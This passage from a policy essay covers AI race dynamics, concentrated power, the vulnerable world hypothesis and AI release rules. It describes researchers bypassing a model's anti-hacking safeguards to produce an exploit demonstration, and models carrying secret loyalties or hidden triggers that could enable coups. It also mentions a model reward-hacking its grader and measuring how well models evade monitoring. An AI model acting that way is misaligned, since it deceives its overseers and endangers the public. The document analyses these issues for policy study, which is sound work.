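More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but in the last row they make it less likely. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Safety advocates are therefore right that competition can reduce care, but the model does not show that it always does.

The race also becomes more dangerous when developers know more about ability. With two bitter rivals and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each knows its own ability. This finding is a problem for people who want AI companies to disclose what their systems can do. It doesn't count against disclosing safety measures, because the model doesn't cover that kind of disclosure.

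A safety rule that binds everybody can benefit the racers themselves. When μ is 1, five bitter rivals each choose a safety level of 0.2. Each has a 20% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20% chance of success, so it succeeds 4% of the time. If a rule forced all five to be completely safe, each would succeed 20% of the time. No team could be that careful alone without hurting its chance of winning. This gives company leaders a reason to ask for rules that slow them and their competitors equally, as Amodei did when he called for frontier companies to pace development together.

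The model assumes a single race with one winner, and it leaves out customers, employees and courts. It doesn't easily explain why OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors kept selling their models. A company may lose more from a scandal than it gains from finishing first. But in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt powerful technologies whatever their people want. Japan, for example, had limited its technology for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade.

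### Deregulating to win

Governments race too, and some politicians want to remove safety rules so that their country reaches advanced AI first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes every country less secure. The case for it rests on the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules seriously slow progress, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

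Abiri's case against a lasting lead is strong. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and the best open-weight models have since stayed within a few months of closed ones. His claim that deregulation often slows innovation is weaker. Clear rules can encourage investment, but research on apps and patents after the GDPR mostly suggests that the regulation slowed innovation.

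On security, Abiri argues that a country without safeguards makes its own systems easier to misuse for propaganda, hacking and eventually biological weapons. Its rivals drop their safeguards to keep up, so no country gains a lasting lead, and accidents and attacks increase for all of them. He expects the race to end, in the long run, in the release of systems that nobody can control.

But short leads also make the race more tempting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to 1. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. A government may also believe that a few months' lead at the right moment would be decisive. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but a country that stops alone remains exposed to the systems others build. His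 argument therefore supports an agreement between rivals more strongly than unilateral restraint.

### Putting everything into one project

Some people propose ending the race, at least among democracies, by merging their leading companies into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single project would avoid the unilateralist's curse, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

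Suppose 20 companies each sell an AI banking agent to a twentieth of all customers, and each agent has an independent 2% chance of a hidden flaw. There is a 33% chance that some customers lose money, but almost no chance that all of them do. If one company serves everybody, the average loss is the same, but there is a 2% chance that every customer loses money. Having many developers is therefore safer when a mistake harms only the developer's own customers, but having fewer is safer when one mistake can hurt everyone. Sutton's comparison with a coral reef suits banking agents much better than it suits a model that could help start a pandemic.

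In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects less racing between Western companies if they merge into one project. But regulation could also restrain them, and companies sometimes compete to look safer, for instance by publishing safety research or testing each other's models.

It is unclear how merging American AI projects into one would affect the race with China. Pooling America's chips could give it a larger lead, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold America back by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably protect its model weights better from theft, but it would also attract more determined thieves.

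Forethought's best guess, which it stresses is very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose abuses and little commercial reason to share its best systems. A government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but it could also withdraw that permission, whereas companies in a competitive market have to keep selling to survive.

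The comparison deals less with how the risk of a mistake grows with the number of projects. If each project has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does so is 5.9% with three independent projects and 33% with 20. Three rivals are enough to watch each other and offer customers a choice. A small number of projects may therefore provide most of the protection against concentrated power while adding fairly little risk of mistakes, unless they collude or the government controls them all.

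Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also considers an AGI project run jointly by several governments. This would spread control among countries, but the partners would still need a way to stop the project from ignoring them once its AI became very powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress suddenly accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

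### How a few people could seize power

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to help them. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey every order. Company leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade faster than anyone else could respond. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to forbid AI from assisting coups, inspect models for secret loyalties, and give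 several independent parties access to the most capable systems.

Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, and current AI cannot replace an army. Secret loyalties are the most immediate technical concern. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe agreed with his host that a developer can train a model to change its behaviour completely when a hidden trigger appears, and that others would find this extremely hard to detect.

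Having several developers protects people best against a group that wants exclusive access, because the group's rivals have comparable systems. It protects them less against a government that can command every developer. When the United States directed Anthropic to block foreign users in June 2026, those users lost access even though the company was privately owned. Opponents of central control are right to worry about this government power, but spreading development among companies does not remove the danger unless courts and legislatures can also restrain the government.

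### The vulnerable world

The opposite fear is that a technology may give everybody enormous destructive power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

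Atomic bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because someone elsewhere would have made the same discovery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment.

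Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

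If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Bostrom argues, civilisation would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

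One objection is that such a system would itself be catastrophic in the wrong hands. Bostrom accepts that it could help despots prevent rebellion and let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He presents his argument as one consideration among many, but he also expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

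*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and disputes that mass surveillance would be necessary even if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Narrower measures may be enough for some dangers. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own the machines. Closed AI models are similar, because people can use them without having a copy.

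The physicist Michael Nielsen contrasts this with a "Friendly World", in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he adds that the danger depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it. If so, better defences could make a vulnerable world safer without everyone having to wear a surveillance camera.

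### Buterin's defensive technology

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes a plan that relies on such defences. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that no single company runs. He fears that superintelligent AI will bring "doom", and also that it will permanently disempower humanity. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, rather than slow all technology. The "d" in d/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive.

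Air filters in schools and offices, for example, would slow the spread of every airborne disease, whether it came from nature or a laboratory, without giving anyone the power to spy on others. More secure software would likewise protect people without requiring them to trust a central authority. Buterin thinks such trust is often misplaced. Bitcoinist reports that he cites the World Health Organization's early denial that Covid spread through the air. According to Fortune (2023), he also criticised OpenAI's board for relying on secret information when it tried to dismiss Sam Altman.

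Defence is difficult to fund because the buyer gets only part of the benefit. A shop that buys an air filter, for example, bears the whole cost but also protects its customers. Nielsen argues that markets therefore provide too little safety, and objects that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to align profit with defence. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, including through open models, though he admits that future harm would be difficult to price. He also credits Buterin with helping to develop new ways of funding public goods.

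Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic, makes nearly the opposite criticism. He leads the effective accelerationism movement and debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to MEXC, Verdon believes that open competition spreads power faster than any regulation or technical design can concentrate it, and that decentralised systems may be too slow and fragmented to matter. On the first point, competition has spread access to AI much more than it has spread the means of building it. The small size of pooled training runs supports him on the second.

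Defensive AI is also hard to separate from offensive AI, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help someone repair or exploit it. Buterin therefore adds two measures for AI itself, according to Coinlive: legal liability for users, AI service providers and developers, and a global "soft pause" built into industrial hardware. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new AI data centres in December 2025, Buterin preferred an emergency button that could cut computing power by 90% to 99% while letting smaller systems keep running.

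In Buterin's version of the pause, large AI machines would need a fresh signature every week from each of three international bodies. Nobody could approve one company's machines without approving everyone's, which would prevent favouritism. But each body would have a veto, so the unilateralist's curse would apply in reverse, and one body's mistake could stop all the machines. If each wrongly withheld a signature in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year would be about 14%. A mistaken pause could end the following week, so this is a much smaller danger than a permanent world authority. Still, Buterin's plan for decentralisation depends on central institutions in an emergency.

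### How concentrated development is now

Computing power is highly concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies owned 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so the shares are rough. Chip supply is even more concentrated, since only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips.

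Capability is less concentrated than computing power. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 came from companies. But on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, the gap between the best model and the tenth best had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. A handful of developers can therefore build frontier models. There are enough of them to race one another, and their small number worries people who fear concentrated power.

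Comparisons of open and closed models include only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had the model about seven months before the public did. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra to itself. If a closed model is six months ahead of the best open one when it is released, and its developer has already used it for three months, the developer's real lead is nine months.

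*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that companies that had made their own AI safe could use their lead of about six months to prepare for dangerous open models. A longer internal lead would give them more time, but also give a few people exclusive use of the most capable systems, one of the conditions that Davidson and his co-authors fear could make a coup possible.

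## What laws and proposals require before release

A company that is several months ahead of its rivals decides largely for itself when to use a new model, sell it or publish its weights. Laws in Europe, China and the United States limit this freedom, but they differ in what triggers them, what the developer must prove, who can stop a release and how they treat open weights.

A law may be strict in one of these respects and permissive in another. For example, it might require the maker of the banking agent to publish a long safety plan before selling the agent, but give no official the power to reject the plan. The company could then go ahead with a poor plan, and anyone who wanted to stop the agent would still have to prove that it does harm.

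| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Use in areas such as hiring, lending or medicine | Show that the product meets the requirements before selling it | National authorities | Same duties |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The Commission, after release | No exemption at this level |
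| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety documents, report incidents | Nobody | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Nobody | No exemption |
| China's rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the Chinese public | Pass a security assessment and register | The internet regulator | No registration for publishing weights alone |

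### Europe

The AI Act comes closest to precaution in its rules on high-risk uses, although in most areas companies may assess their own products. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan, but may not include an agent that only pays bills. The July 2026 amendment postponed these rules until at least December 2027. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

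The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training ends. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model. If an evaluation later raises serious concerns, the Commission can restrict the model or order a recall. A recall can't reach downloaded weights, which is a good reason for the Act's exemption for open-source developers to end at 10²⁵ operations.

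### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, though some provisions start later, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold have to publish less. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that the law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the promises in its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

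The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills at first. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to replace the prohibition with disclosure duties like California's. The act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

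Disclosure can still affect how developers behave. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A disclosure duty that binds every large developer reduces that temptation, but it gives officials no power to act on the information disclosed.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. His order sets no safety standard of its own. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so both laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

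In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### China

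China regulates AI services tightly but places relatively few restrictions on releasing model weights. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The accompanying technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of permissible ones. Most of the forbidden subjects are types of content, such as challenges to the state, discrimination and false information.

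A company that publishes weights without offering a service in China doesn't have to register. The government therefore supervises the output Chinese citizens receive from a model more closely than what anyone can do with a downloaded copy. China's example suggests that open weights and central control can coexist, since a state can encourage developers to publish models and still decide which assistants its people may use.

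### Testing the 10²⁶ trigger

A trigger based on training compute can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence about misses. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

SB 53 would therefore require no report at release for most of those models. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a developer's smaller models may add little to what people can already do. Missing models that advanced the frontier is more serious, since the law exists to cover them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had also left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

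backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. A reply noted that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold. In that case, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company and its largest models, but not every model near the frontier. backslashN was more pessimistic about international agreements, because inspectors who watch only the largest computing sites could miss a dangerous model being trained at a smaller one.

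Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated his objection that the threshold would burden smaller developers, and said it was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used for leading frontier models. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, which were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations for most of the year's Claude models.

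Even a lower threshold goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below 10²⁵ after

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

Lawmakers could instead test what each model can do. But *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), although it criticises compute as a measure of danger, warns that a test with many qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. The EU combines a compute threshold with judgement, since the Commission can add a model below 10²⁵ to the list if it is unusually capable or widely used. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that lawmakers regulate developers by how much they spend on AI research, whatever the size of each model. Their rule would have covered the Claude models that the 10²⁶ threshold missed, but it would not cover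 a small team that found a much cheaper method.

### The suspension of Fable 5

No American law gives the federal government a general power to block an AI model because it is unsafe. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

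On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

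At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a program that called Fable about once a minute. The calls began to fail at 9.59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

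The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass. There is a reasonable case for the officials' position. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers had found one gap in the safeguards within three days, criminals might find a wider one, and officials could not know on a Friday evening how far the problem went. They could also restore access to a closed model later, but might be unable to undo the damage from a major attack.

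Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk and suspending Fable protected almost nobody. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, but others can repeat its test because the models are already available.

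On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests and computing power for research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable had thus gone through something like a licensing process, although Congress had not created one.

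The case shows that emergency precaution can work quickly on a closed model, but also what goes wrong when officials have to improvise. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a user is. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a French hospital's security team. It would also have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model they might have helped to repair. No published standard defined how serious a bypass must be to justify restrictions, so neither side could point to a test that Fable had passed or failed. A company whose best product is unavailable is also in a weak position to refuse the government's conditions.

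Officials could easily use such a power to pursue a political grudge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce". But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so a grudge is a less convincing explanation for the restrictions on Anthropic.

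*Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, doubted that governments should interfere with releases at all, but argued that if they do, companies need a stable and predictable process. It disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) still described the federal role before release as unsettled.

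Anthropic and several large technology companies have since begun to draft a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. Such a scale could give officials a threshold for emergency action, but a regulator would be unwise to let the companies alone set that threshold.

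### Proposals to slow or stop frontier AI

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. They wanted governments to have the means to slow down before they needed to. The letter does not settle what would trigger a slowdown or who would order one, so people who disagree about when to slow down could all sign it.

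Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 is more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would require by law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
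- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or further training.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with access roughly like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

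Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. Unlike SB 53, the plan would put much of the burden of proof on developers and cover models that a company does not release.

Limiting the pace of the whole industry requires a way to measure that pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model gains from later training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic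 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which taught later versions of o3 to do what their grader rewarded. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Those measures cover more of the danger but are harder for an outsider to check.

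The Fable case is the best argument against giving the government the power Amodei proposes. Officials suspended a model on thin evidence under an old law, and they could do the same under a new one. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. This would probably improve on June's improvised order, but only if companies could challenge a decision before an independent judge within days.

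Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Such a ban could leave the banking agent and most other products alone, and so burden ordinary businesses less than broad licensing would. But someone would have to recognise superintelligence before a developer finished building it, and no agreed test exists. If lawmakers used training compute instead, they would face the problem Kaplan's figures show. A national ban would also bind only one country, which is why many supporters of a ban also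 want an international agreement.

### Legal options for open weights

A law can exempt open weights, as the AI Act partly does below its threshold, or treat them like any other release, as SB 53 does. It can also require developers to test an open model on the assumption that somebody will remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did voluntarily before it published gpt-oss. The evidence on GLM-5.3 supports this requirement most directly, though it would block some models that a closed developer could release safely.

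A safe harbour would protect the developer of an open-weight model from liability for crimes that strangers later committed with the weights. To qualify, the developer would have to take steps before publishing the model, such as testing a copy without safeguards, reporting the results and giving defenders early access. Uncertainty about liability affects small teams most, because a university laboratory cannot insure itself against everything that millions of unknown users might do.

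However, a developer would have little legal reason to do more than the list required. Suppose a further test costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. The test is worth $10 million to society, but a developer with full protection has no financial reason to pay for it. Victims might also have nobody to sue, since the criminal may be impossible to find. A government could reduce both problems by updating the list regularly and refusing protection to developers who ignored evidence of a danger.

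### Designs between the two defaults

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, calls one intermediate design "radical optionality". Governments would hold off on strict restrictions but invest heavily in their ability to act later, for example by hiring experts, collecting information from developers and preparing legal powers. This applies the economists' idea of option value to government, since waiting to regulate keeps the choice open only if the government can still regulate when the evidence arrives.

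Suppose attackers start using a closed model, and the damage doubles every week. A government that takes 13 weeks to respond will face about 8,000 times the initial weekly damage, while one that takes two weeks will face four times as much. So preparation is very valuable when harm grows steadily and somebody can stop it. It helps much less in the cases safety advocates fear most, which are a sudden catastrophe and the misuse of published weights that no official can withdraw.

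Regulators and the public also depend on what companies choose to reveal, a weakness that embedded evaluators address. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI systems.

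*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of the arrangement, shows its limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore knew which findings they were being asked to take on trust, but they could not check the reasoning themselves.

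Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might well help its rivals do so. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, as drug regulators read trade secrets. Evaluators also need protection from the company they inspect. If the company can choose them and end their access, they may become reluctant to criticise it, much as the American aviation regulator became too close to Boeing. A legal duty like the one Amodei proposes would help, provided the company did not select its own evaluators.

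Staged approval moves a product from precaution towards permission as evidence accumulates. In Utah's trial of an AI that prescribes acne treatments, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and then they check only a weekly sample. This lets the company start with incomplete evidence while giving patients the most protection early on, when doctors know least about the system.

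How much the stages reveal depends on how rare the mistakes are. The table assumes that they occur independently.

| Share of patients with a serious mistake | Chance of at least one among 100 | Chance of at least one among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

The first 500 patients should therefore reveal a common fault if doctors recognise it, but they may well not reveal a rare one. That is acceptable for a short list of acne creams, because their side effects are usually mild and the weekly checks continue. The maker of the banking agent could likewise start with small transfers and raise the limit gradually. As with Waymo's record, 500 harmless uses would be little reassurance about a frontier model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer could still begin with closed access for selected testers and widen it in stages, and it could reverse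 any stage except publishing the weights.
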